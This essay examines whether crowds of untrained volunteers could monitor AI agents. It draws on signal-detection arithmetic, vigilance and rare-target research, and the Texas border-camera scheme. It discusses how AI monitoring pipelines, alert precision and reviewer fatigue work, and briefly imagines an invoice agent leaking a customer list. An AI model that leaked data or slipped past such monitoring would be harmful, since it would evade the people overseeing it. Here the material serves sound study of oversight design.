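# What volunteer monitoring schemes show about using crowds to oversee AI

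## Volunteers as overseers and the arithmetic of rare events

Volunteer monitoring schemes ask members of the public to watch for trouble and report it. The internet made this possible on a large scale. Between 2006 and 2012 the state of Texas put live pictures from its border with Mexico online and invited anyone to report what they saw. A British company, Internet Eyes, offered people money to watch shop cameras for thieves. Volunteers on Wikipedia check other people's edits, volunteers on Reddit remove posts that break the rules, and contributors to Community Notes on the social network X write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. These schemes have little else in common, but in each one many people, mostly without special training, look through a stream of largely harmless material for the few items that need attention.

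Companies that run AI agents face a similar problem, because agents now generate more activity than the people responsible for them can read. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies could recruit many non-experts to help check what agents do, and the older volunteer schemes provide some of the closest evidence on how those recruits might behave.

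### What overseeing an AI system involves

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's behavior and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) similarly defines it as people monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what an automated system does. An overseer, then, is a person who checks what a system or another person does and can influence a decision or raise an alert, which is a report that something needs attention.

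Overseers review outputs, such as a finished piece of code or a drafted letter. They also read action logs (or transcripts), which record the steps an agent took, and respond to alerts from software or other people. Oversight can happen at different times. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a 2026 summary from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists auditing a model before release, monitoring its behaviour in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

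People who use agents for their own work seem to watch them live less often than they oversee them in other ways. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in the summer of 2025. The developers set limits on an agent in advance, planned tasks with it, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the result afterwards. They talked most about the review and rarely followed the log as it appeared. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the sample represents well-equipped enthusiasts rather than users in general.

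Oversight means being able to intervene as well as watch. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can disregard or reverse its output and bring it to a safe halt, through a stop button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Article 14* comes into force on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, take away its tools or undo its actions. They point out that without this authority, a person can approve what an agent does but has no real means of intervening.

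### Why volume makes people think of crowds

Organisations already rely heavily on human checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on human evaluation. How much checking a system needs is hard to predict from its accuracy. The same paper describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but to reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

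Those people have limited time, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce intermediate steps and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent received dozens or hundreds of security prompts a day asking them to permit an action, and approved 97% of them. Anthropic infers that many users were clicking by reflex. This is plausible, especially since the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, but the 97% figure does not establish it. If nearly all the proposed actions were harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automated check.

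Other 2026 work treats human attention as limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who is interrupted five times and reads every request with one who, by the three-hundredth routine approval, lets a malicious action through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the point to whole institutions, arguing that review becomes nominal where the volume of AI output persistently exceeds the capacity to review it. Giving the same reviewers more to read is unlikely to help. In user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026), people who checked an agent's work through a wordy display of its steps missed small errors that had large effects.

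Reid and colleagues call this condition oversight saturation. They recommend that an organisation set a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Slowing or pausing agents loses some of the benefit of using them. The supply of experts limits how many reviewers an organisation can add, so a large pool of non-experts starts to look attractive.

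Software can also do much of the work. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal coding agents covered tens of millions of agent runs and produced roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which people then investigated. This triage greatly reduces the human work, but nobody sees an incident the software misses unless someone samples the unflagged runs. A crowd could in principle review the alerts or search the much larger set of unflagged runs.

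Both would depart from normal practice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the overseer is typically an expert in the subject or someone trained to detect AI failures. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the law also requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An untrained crowd probably could not meet that requirement alone, but it might still send alerts to people who can.

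### Four jobs that discussions of oversight run together

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices uploads a customer list to an outside website. Somebody reading the transcript flags the upload. Somebody who knows the business must then work out whether it is a leak, since the site might belong to the company's accountants and the upload might happen every month. If it is a leak, a person with authority has to decide whether to stop this one agent, stop every agent of its kind or wait for more information. Then someone with access to the systems has to cut the agent off, try to get the file deleted and tell the customers.

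Noticing an incident, judging a flagged item, deciding what to do and responding are four separate jobs. They correspond closely to the loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. In their hospital example, a single radiologist can do all four by spotting a mistaken AI finding, recognising a danger to the patient, overriding the system and correcting the report. A volunteer scheme usually divides the jobs among strangers, so an alert can stall at any handover.

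The jobs require different things. Noticing takes attention and a rough idea of what trouble looks like. Judging takes context, a standard for what counts as harm, and sometimes more than one person. Under the AI Act, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before an organisation acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Deciding requires authority and somebody who will answer for the result. Responding requires access and often speed. Untrained volunteers seem best suited to noticing, and companies seem unlikely to let them switch off their systems.

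The distinction also affects what a scheme's statistics mean. The number of alerts measures only noticing. Arrests and deleted posts depend on all four jobs, so a low number of either may be due to inattentive volunteers or to an office that never opened their messages.

### The base-rate calculation

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the watcher has to tell real incidents from harmless items using imperfect evidence. Four quantities describe how well the watcher does this.

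- The **hit rate** is the share of real incidents that watchers report.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless items that watchers wrongly report.
- The **base rate** is the share of all items that are real incidents.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are right.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate only make sense together. A watcher who flags everything has a perfect hit rate and is of no use to anyone. Precision depends on both of them and on the base rate:

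precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

Now suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Watchers read every transcript, catch 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, and later sections reuse them.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
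|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 19,998 | 20,078 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 979,902 | 979,922 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The watchers raise 80 true alerts and 19,998 false ones. Precision is 80 ÷ 20,078, or about 0.4%, so whoever receives the alerts must go through about 250 of them to find each real incident. Precision is this low even though the watchers are right about 98% of the harmless transcripts, because there are so many of these that a small error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

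Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard example of breast screening, in which 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. The harmful transcripts in the example above are a hundred times rarer than cancer is among the women screened.

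Reducing false alarms would raise the watchers' precision more than catching every harmful transcript would. If they caught all 100 harmful transcripts but still flagged 2% of the rest, precision would rise only to 0.5%. If they kept the 80% hit rate but cut false alarms to 0.2%, it would rise to 3.8%. For half of all alerts to be right, they would have to flag no more than about one in 12,500 harmless transcripts. Screening the transcripts with software first could also raise precision. If the software picked out 10,000 transcripts that included all 100 harmful ones, the original watchers would raise 80 true alerts and 198 false ones, a precision of 29%. This assumes that the software misses nothing and the watchers do as well on the selected transcripts, which may be harder to tell apart.

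The assumed hit rate may be too high. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. At that rate, the watchers in the example would find about 14 harmful transcripts a day instead of 80. The comparison is loose because the testers were busy with a coding task and nobody had told them to look for danger. The example also holds the hit rate constant, but in real watches it tends to fall over time (the vigilance decrement) and to be lower when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examines the prevalence effect in people who label medical images.

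Even with a precision of 0.4%, the watchers reduce a million transcripts to about 20,000 and keep four-fifths of the harmful ones. Before anyone reads a transcript, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.80 ÷ 0.02, or 40, which raises them to about 1 to 250. Whether this filtering is useful enough depends on how much work the next stage requires. If a trained judge needs five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts takes about 1,670 hours, or an eight-hour day for about 209 people.

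It also depends on how a false alarm affects people. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to air passenger screening, where even an extremely accurate system will wrongly flag many people and expose them to violations of their rights. A false alarm about an AI transcript mostly wastes a reviewer's time, but the transcript may contain someone's private information, and stopping an agent by mistake can be expensive.

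### Four questions to ask of any scheme

The calculation assumes that watchers read the last transcript of the day as carefully as the first. A scheme's records can show how long people watched at a sitting and whether they kept finding things. Seeded tests, in which the operator mixes in unannounced items with known answers, give better evidence. Without them, an operator who receives few alerts cannot tell whether there was little to report or the watchers had stopped paying attention.

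**How many alerts are right?** Readers first need to know who counted, and what they counted as right. The organisation running a scheme usually holds the figures and often has a reason to want them high. Precision is easier to measure than the hit rate because somebody can check the alerts that arrived, while unreported incidents stay unknown unless another source records them.

Anyone can join a public scheme, including people who want to mislead it, harass someone or protect a friend. They can file false reports or withhold true ones. In the worked example, 200 people each sending 100 false alerts a day would double the false alarms and halve the precision. A much smaller group could do damage if it concentrated on a single target.

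Reading a million transcripts a day at three minutes each would take 50,000 volunteers working an hour a day. If half of them dropped out each month, the operator would have to find and train 25,000 replacements a month to keep the number steady. Retention, the share of volunteers still active after a given time, therefore matters as much as the number who sign up. People's reasons for joining matter too, because someone who joined out of curiosity, for pay or to catch a particular kind of offender may not continue once the work turns out to be mostly uneventful.

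## How attention falls during long watches for rare events

The public camera schemes did not test how well their viewers sustained attention. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, first in laboratories and later with airport screeners and security camera operators. Detection tends to decline over a watch, which is called the vigilance decrement. The prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, is a separate problem because it can occur even at the start of a watch.

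### The clock test

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know how long airborne radar operators should work at a stretch. He sat people in front of a pointer that moved around a plain white face in equal steps, once a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, the pointer made a double step, which they had to report. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Detection fell sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low for the rest of the watch, but it recovered fully in the people who took a break.

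Mackworth also tried to restore people's attention during a watch. One group received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Telling another group to expect more signals at a certain point made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, treats the call as an interruption. Klein and Feltmate report that urging people to be attentive had no effect, while feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. The distinction matters because an operator can easily interrupt volunteers but may struggle to motivate them.

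Researchers have since found this vigilance decrement in many other tasks. *Predicting Human Performance III*, an early review of experiments with simple visual signals, estimated that the decline stops after about 35 minutes. In harder tasks, a decline can appear within minutes.

### What changes when people report less

A watcher who reports fewer incidents may have become worse at telling them from harmless items, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or the watcher may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). The watcher may also have stopped looking for part of the time.

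These changes affect the alerts an operator receives in different ways. Suppose the watchers in the earlier example, who at first caught 80 of the day's 100 harmful transcripts, now catch only 60.

| Reason for the fall | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall (original example) | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Lower sensitivity, same false alarm rate | 60 | 19,998 | 0.3% |
| Not looking for a quarter of the time | 60 | about 15,000 | 0.4% |
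| Stricter criterion | 60 | about 4,100 | 1.4% |

The last row uses the standard signal detection model, in which the evidence from harmful and harmless transcripts follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, more than triples in that row even though the watchers miss twice as many harmful transcripts. An operator who tracked only precision would conclude that the watchers had improved.

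Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which change causes the decrement. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became stricter about reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers became less sensitive to it. The largest attempt to settle the matter, a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues that Klein and Feltmate summarise, covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell during the watch in the great majority of these conditions. The average fall was 0.71 on a standardised scale, calculated by dividing the change between the first and last parts of a watch by a measure of the variation in scores.

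The predicted fall in attention depended heavily on the type of task. It was steepest, at about 1.0, when items arrived quickly and people had to compare a physical feature, such as brightness, with a remembered standard. The same kind of task showed almost no fall at the slowest pace. When the targets were symbols and everything needed for the comparison was on the screen, the predicted fall was near zero at a slow pace and about 0.5 at a fast one.

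The meta-analysis contains very little evidence on slow tasks that involve symbols, such as reading agent transcripts. Only four of its 138 conditions were of this kind, and in a typical "symbol" task in this literature, people try to spot a blurred zero among other blurred digits.

The meta-analysis has not settled the argument either. Many vigilance experiments produce so few false alarms that their estimates of sensitivity are unreliable, and Klein and Feltmate add that a person who stops looking will appear to have both lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) favor the criterion explanation in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

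### Tired, bored or saving effort

The oldest explanation is that watching is too undemanding to keep people alert, so their minds wander. But Grier et al. (2003) point to evidence that people who do vigilance tasks rate them as mentally very demanding. The rival view is that sustained attention uses up a limited resource. Rubinstein proposed a third explanation in 2020 for inspection work, that people save effort by speeding up and changing how readily they respond. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes a related argument, that motivation and effort make people more cautious about reporting.

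If detection falls because attention runs out, breaks and shorter shifts should restore it, a slower stream of items should preserve it, and extra pay should have limited effect once it has run out. If boredom is the problem, a change of activity should work about as well as a rest. If people are saving effort, pay or feedback that rewards finding targets should keep detection up, and a shorter shift should help mainly because people have less reason to pace themselves. These predictions are loose, and reviewers were already complaining in the 1960s that theories of vigilance were too vague to test properly.

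Mackworth's half-hour break fits all of these explanations. The effect of brief interruptions is harder to explain by depletion. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second pauses every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. But some tasks produce larger declines at a faster pace, as one would expect from depletion.

Feedback gives a more direct test of motivation. In an 18-minute task in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), sensitivity fell by 1.09 standardised units between the first and last blocks for people who received no feedback, but by only 0.40 for those who received it periodically. Feedback should not have helped this much if people had simply run out of attention. But the feedback group still declined, so motivation is probably only part of the explanation. *Examining the association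 between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025) also lists stress, motivation and a tendency to mind-wander among the reasons some people decline more than others.

### Rare targets and the prevalence effect

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In their explanation, people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" learn to give up each search sooner, often before they would have found a target.

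In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these people had seen the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults search for a tool among everyday objects, and let half of them press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of pictures contained a tool, the lowest rate tested, people without this option missed 31% of the tools. People with it missed 27% before their corrections and 10% after. However, each person saw only about 20 tools in that part of the experiment, and answers took less than three seconds on average, a speed that gives people many chances to press the wrong key.

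Later work has given the objection limited support. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved the detection of rare targets: bursts of pictures in which targets were common and people received feedback. It also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. The medical evidence conflicts, because Fleck and Mitroff had pointed to a 2003 study of radiologists that found no significant effect. Still, hasty key presses cannot easily explain why a radiologist misses a tumour.

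Incentives seem to help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when all rewards were equal, though how common a target was still influenced them more than its reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people's own interest in a task can also reduce their tendency to miss rare targets. This is mildly encouraging for volunteer schemes, provided volunteers stay interested.

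### The same effect in online crowds

The largest body of evidence comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of these searches. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff, one of the researchers and a co-writer of the objection about key presses, suggests that players learn how often each item appears and give less attention to the rarest. A crowd checking AI agents might therefore become good at spotting common problems but miss rarer, more serious ones.

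*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* tested 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The users had to identify cancerous blood cells. They were shown the correct answer after a third of the images, and 20% of the remaining images showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback images also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the remaining images. When half of the feedback images did, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms. This shift appeared even when people had unlimited time and gave their answer as a probability on a slider, so slips of the finger are an unlikely cause.

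Asking several people does not necessarily solve the problem. The same paper reanalyses an experiment in which students missed an average of 51% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. Taking the majority answer of seven students raised the miss rate. If each person has a 40% chance of catching a rare case and they judge independently, the chance that a majority catches it is 35% with three people and 29% with seven. Majority voting improves detection only when each person is more likely than not to catch a rare case.

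### Security cameras and baggage X-rays

In laboratory studies, students usually watch for simple targets. In a more realistic test, *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) showed a 90-minute surveillance video to 42 professional camera operators and 31 novices, who had to detect four kinds of behaviour. Participants detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Detection declined over time among the novices and the operators who did general surveillance. Among specialist operators, it held steady for the first hour and then improved. Volunteers would presumably resemble the novices, at least at first.

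People can also miss something obvious because they are concentrating on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, asked 84 soldiers with camera-monitoring experience and 87 civilians without it to describe suspicious activity in footage of an alleyway. During an apparent drug deal and bicycle theft, a woman walked into view for nine seconds. In one version she left a parcel on the ground, and 55% of viewers missed her. In the other she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder, and 79% missed her. Experienced viewers were no better at noticing her. In a pilot test, all 20 people who knew what to look for saw her, so the instructions a scheme gives its watchers may determine much of what they find.

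Airport screeners do much better than the clock test would suggest. European rules limit them to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, but Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no fall in performance over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month field study of 22 screeners at an international airport. They worked for up to 60 minutes at a time while software inserted images of fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags. Their hit rate stayed stable at low and average workloads and fell over time only when bags came quickly. Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern in an earlier airport study, where the hit rate dropped from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes when screeners saw more than 5.4 images a minute.

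These screeners had advantages that a volunteer might lack. They were trained, received immediate feedback on the fictional threats, and saw those threats more often than real ones. They could also stop when tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the stable hit rate at 60 minutes comes partly from people who felt able to continue.

### Watching for an AI's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people notice errors in an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic programming skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had an error that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. The researchers had a result for 71 of the errors that the checks missed,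 and participants fixed 28 of these (39%).

In 79% of the cases where people missed the hidden error, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading. An operator who measured attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the less careful watchers.

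A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a task with a failed check, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare events, because four of the six tasks contained an error. Participants were also responsible for finishing the code, whereas a volunteer would be checking work done for somebody else. Still, participants missed most of the hidden errors, even though the conditions should have made errors relatively easy to expect. People would probably miss a larger share if errors were rare.

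### What carries over to volunteers who can leave

Short visits should spare volunteers much of the vigilance decrement, because someone who stops after ten minutes avoids the long watch that Mackworth studied. Letting people choose their own breaks also seems to do no harm. In a study by Chavaillaz and colleagues, which the 2023 airport paper describes, novices who screened simulated baggage for an hour did equally well whether they took fixed breaks or paused when they liked. A scheme could reasonably suggest sessions of 15 or 20 minutes, or shorter ones if the material is difficult or arrives quickly.

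The prevalence effect is a bigger worry, because harmful items stay just as rare when volunteers leave early. At three minutes per transcript and one harmful transcript in 10,000, a volunteer would read for an average of 500 hours before encountering one. At an hour a day, that is more than 16 months, and most volunteers would quit long before then. If software first raised the share of harmful transcripts to 1%, the average wait would fall to five hours, but Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 30% of targets at that prevalence. Seeded tests could give volunteers more targets to find.

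New volunteers may behave differently from laboratory participants, who often know how rare the targets are or learn it over hundreds of trials. Someone who joins a scheme expecting to catch a dangerous AI might report too much at first and too little after a few quiet weeks. Experiments that require people to stay cannot show this, and neither can the DiagnosUs study, which excluded anyone who labelled fewer than 200 images. People who leave early could make up a large part of the workforce in a volunteer scheme.

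## The Texas Virtual Border Watch, 2006 to 2012

The Texas border cameras were online for a month in 2006 and again from 2008 to 2012. Viewers spent most of their time looking at empty scrubland or a quiet stretch of river, and they could leave whenever they liked. Public money paid for the scheme, so journalists could obtain its internal reports, which give an unusually detailed record. But most of the figures come from the people who ran the scheme, and several figures conflict.

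### The test of November 2006

Governor Rick Perry announced the idea in June 2006, while running for re-election. He promised to spend $5 million and line the border with hundreds of cameras. A trial site opened days before the vote. His spokeswoman called the timing a coincidence. Peterson, reporting for the Associated Press, described grainy pictures from cameras placed so high that it was hard to tell a person from a bush. The public could watch eight cameras' feeds, while police had access to about 15.

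The test ran from 3 to 30 November and cost $200,000. About 220,000 people registered, and viewers sent 14,800 e-mails, according to News On 6's *Test run of Texas border cameras to catch illegal immigrants apprehended 10* (2007). The site helped the authorities catch 10 people crossing illegally, in a month when officials apprehended more than 12,000. It also led to one drug bust and disrupted one smuggling route. State officials said they had only wanted to find out whether the idea and the technology worked.

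Most of the e-mails were apparently not alerts. *Border camera program blasted as waste* (Brezosky, 2009) counts 2,780 reports of suspicious activity, about 19% of the e-mails. If each of the 12 successes came from a separate report, about one report in 230 led to a success. That rate is close to the 0.4% precision in the earlier worked example, but a report can be correct even if no officer arrives in time. The state's homeland security director said some e-mails had helped officers chase back people trying to cross, so the share of correct reports may have been much higher.

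### From a click to a sheriff

State lawmakers declined to pay for more cameras in 2007. Perry then found $2 million in federal grant money that his office controlled, but no vendor would do the job for that price. He gave the money to the Texas Border Sheriff's Coalition, an association of 20 sheriffs, which hired BlueServo, a small social networking company. The company would receive at least $625,000, according to Grissom's El Paso Times article *Border cameras net 2 million hits, 1 drug bust, 6 illegal entries* (2008). BlueServo was also supposed to sell advertising until the site paid for itself, and could keep any profit after that. The site opened on 19 or 20 November 2008, depending on the source.

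Joana Moll, an artist and researcher who watched from Spain, describes the viewer's screen in The New Inquiry's *The Virtual Watchers* (2016). It showed two live pictures at a time, which viewers chose from a menu of 25. Each picture had three buttons below it: green for comments, blue for questions and red for reporting suspicious activity. A caption described what to look for at that location. In one example from Security Today's *Justice League* (2009), viewers were to report "four or five young men in a boat" by day, and any movement of people, boats or vehicles at night. Such captions probably helped, because people in the camera experiments often missed events that nobody had told them to expect.

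A viewer who pressed the red button wrote a short report to the sheriff's office responsible for that camera. The sheriff could handle the matter or call the US Border Patrol, according to WUSF's *A New Way To Patrol The Texas Border* (2009). The sheriff could also do nothing. Volunteers only spotted and reported activity, while police who had not chosen them and did not know them assessed the reports, decided what to do and responded.

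Registration required only an e-mail address. Moll gave one that did not exist, and the site accepted it. Because viewers reported anonymously, a deputy reading an alert probably could not tell whether its sender had been right before.

### The first year against its targets

The grant came with targets for its first year, June 2008 to June 2009. Grissom obtained the sheriffs' halfway report for *Virtual border surveillance program ineffective, cost millions* (2009) and their year-end report for *Virtual border system ineffective, out of cash* (2009).

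| | Target for the year | By mid-December 2008 | By June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras installed | 200 | 13 | 17 |
| Arrests | 1,200 | 3 | 11 |
| Drug seizures | 500 | 1 | 8 |
| Referrals to the Border Patrol | 4,500 | 6 | about 300 |

By the end of the year, 124,933 people had registered as "virtual Texas deputies". Donald Reay, the coalition's executive director, said some of the targets were impossible and that the halfway figures covered only three weeks of live pictures.

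Both points are reasonable, and adjusting the targets for them changes how the results look. The original plan implied six arrests and 22.5 referrals per camera per year, a referral being a case in which police passed a suspected immigration violator to the Border Patrol. At that rate, 17 cameras running for seven months should have produced about 60 arrests and 220 referrals. The scheme fell far short on arrests but exceeded the target for referrals. The comparison is rough because some of the 17 cameras started late.

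The governor's office responded to the results by changing the targets. When Grissom asked about the halfway report, Perry's spokeswoman, Katherine Cesinger, said the objectives were flawed. After questions about the year-end report, she produced a new version with targets of 15 cameras instead of 200 and 25 arrests instead of 1,200. She said the office had meant to revise the figures months earlier and blamed a "glitch". Measured against the new camera target, the sheriffs appeared to have installed more cameras than planned.

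Perry gave the coalition a second $2 million in September 2009. The Texas Tribune's *$153,800 Per Arrest*, from April 2010, reports that this grant had five objectives instead of 15 and no targets for arrests, seizures or referrals. Its targets included 17 cameras, 17 landowners willing to host them and 230 sightings passed to law enforcement. The coalition beat all three, with 318 sightings in the second half of 2009.

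Reay argued that the coalition should not have to collect arrest figures from every agency that answered a call. His objection was reasonable, because arrests depend on the deputies as well as the watchers. But a target for sightings rewards an operator for passing on more messages, accurate or not. The coalition could have avoided both problems by recording what deputies found when they followed up a sighting.

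By April 2010 the scheme had 29 cameras, and its viewers had helped police make 26 arrests and seize about 7,400 pounds of drugs. The Texas Tribune divided the $4 million in grants by the 26 arrests to get a cost of $153,800 per arrest. That figure includes all of the second grant, which the Tribune had reported only seven months earlier, and leaves out referrals. In the first year, the coalition spent about $1.99 million, or $181,000 per arrest but only about $6,400 per person arrested or referred.

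### What watchers sent

Grissom also obtained the messages, about 3,900 reports and comments, that viewers sent from 2 to 8 February 2009, after a burst of news coverage. Many viewers asked what to look for, and dozens could not tell people from animals. Phyllis Waller, from Oklahoma, wrote "Cow or deer walked by; now out of screen". Another viewer reported an armadillo, and one who had seen a spider on a camera suggested treating the lens with repellent. One asked about rewards, one used an ethnic slur for two people on screen, and one described men crossing the water with a bottle of tequila and a big hat, presumably as a joke.

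These messages were not all false alarms, because the site also invited comments and questions. Grissom did not count how many were right, so the week's precision is unknown. At three minutes each, 3,900 messages would take 195 hours to read and assess, or a full working week for about five people.

Viewers lost nothing by making a mistaken report, which would have encouraged them to report on weaker evidence. One volunteer advised others in a Facebook group for watchers, "When in doubt, report!" Moll opposed the scheme but still felt compelled to press the red button when something moved. But Lee Bowden, a retiree in Lubbock, had made only a couple of reports in several months.

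Viewers also received little feedback. Sutter (2009), in *Guarding the US-Mexico Border, Live from Suburban New York*, interviewed two regular watchers who had sent alerts and never heard whether the alerts had helped. One of them, Sarah Andrews, watched for at least four hours a day and wondered whether it was "a waste of time". The site had an archive of 64 videos, some showing detentions that followed viewers' reports. Watchers could take reassurance from these that some alerts had worked, but could not learn which of their own were mistaken. Judging by the vigilance experiments, the lack of feedback may have made viewers less accurate as well as less motivated.

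### Why some sheriffs stayed out

Two of the 20 sheriffs told the coalition they wanted nothing to do with the cameras. Lupe Treviño of Hidalgo County said his department could not respond to potentially hundreds of calls, and that he would not trust untrained people watching from hundreds of miles away. Omar Lucio of Cameron County expected the reports to lead to futile searches. He also thought even accurate reports would arrive too late, because he had seen smugglers load 1,000 pounds of marijuana into a station wagon and leave within 29 seconds.

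Treviño's fear about volume was realistic for a busy week. The 3,900 messages in February came from about 15 cameras, or about 260 per camera. But the coalition counted 318 sightings in the second half of 2009, fewer than two a day across all the participating counties. Either viewers were writing much less by then, or somebody was sorting the messages before they reached a deputy. Some sorting seems likely even at the start, because viewers sent about 1,500 e-mails in the first month, while the halfway report listed eight incidents reported to law enforcement, against a target of 50,000 for the year.

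Lucio's objection about speed is harder to answer because it would apply even if viewers never made mistakes. A viewer had to notice the smugglers and write a message, then a deputy had to read it and drive to a remote spot. The delay would matter less for people on foot, whom a patrol might still find an hour later. This may partly explain why referrals held up so much better than arrests.

The El Paso County sheriff's office said in 2009 that it had never responded to an alert from the cameras. There may have been nothing to respond to, since a lieutenant there said the following year that the county had no cameras. The Border Patrol was not closely involved either. Its spokesman for the Marfa sector, which includes the Big Bend area, did not know where the cameras were.

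Arvin West, the sheriff of Hudspeth County and chairman of the coalition, was the scheme's main supporter among the sheriffs. He told the Tribune in 2009 that the cameras let small departments keep fewer deputies on patrol, although his own deputies had responded to viewers' reports only "a few times". A company that recruited volunteers to check AI agents could also find that few alerts led to a response if the staff who received them had not agreed to act on them or had no time.

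### Hits, alerts and interdictions

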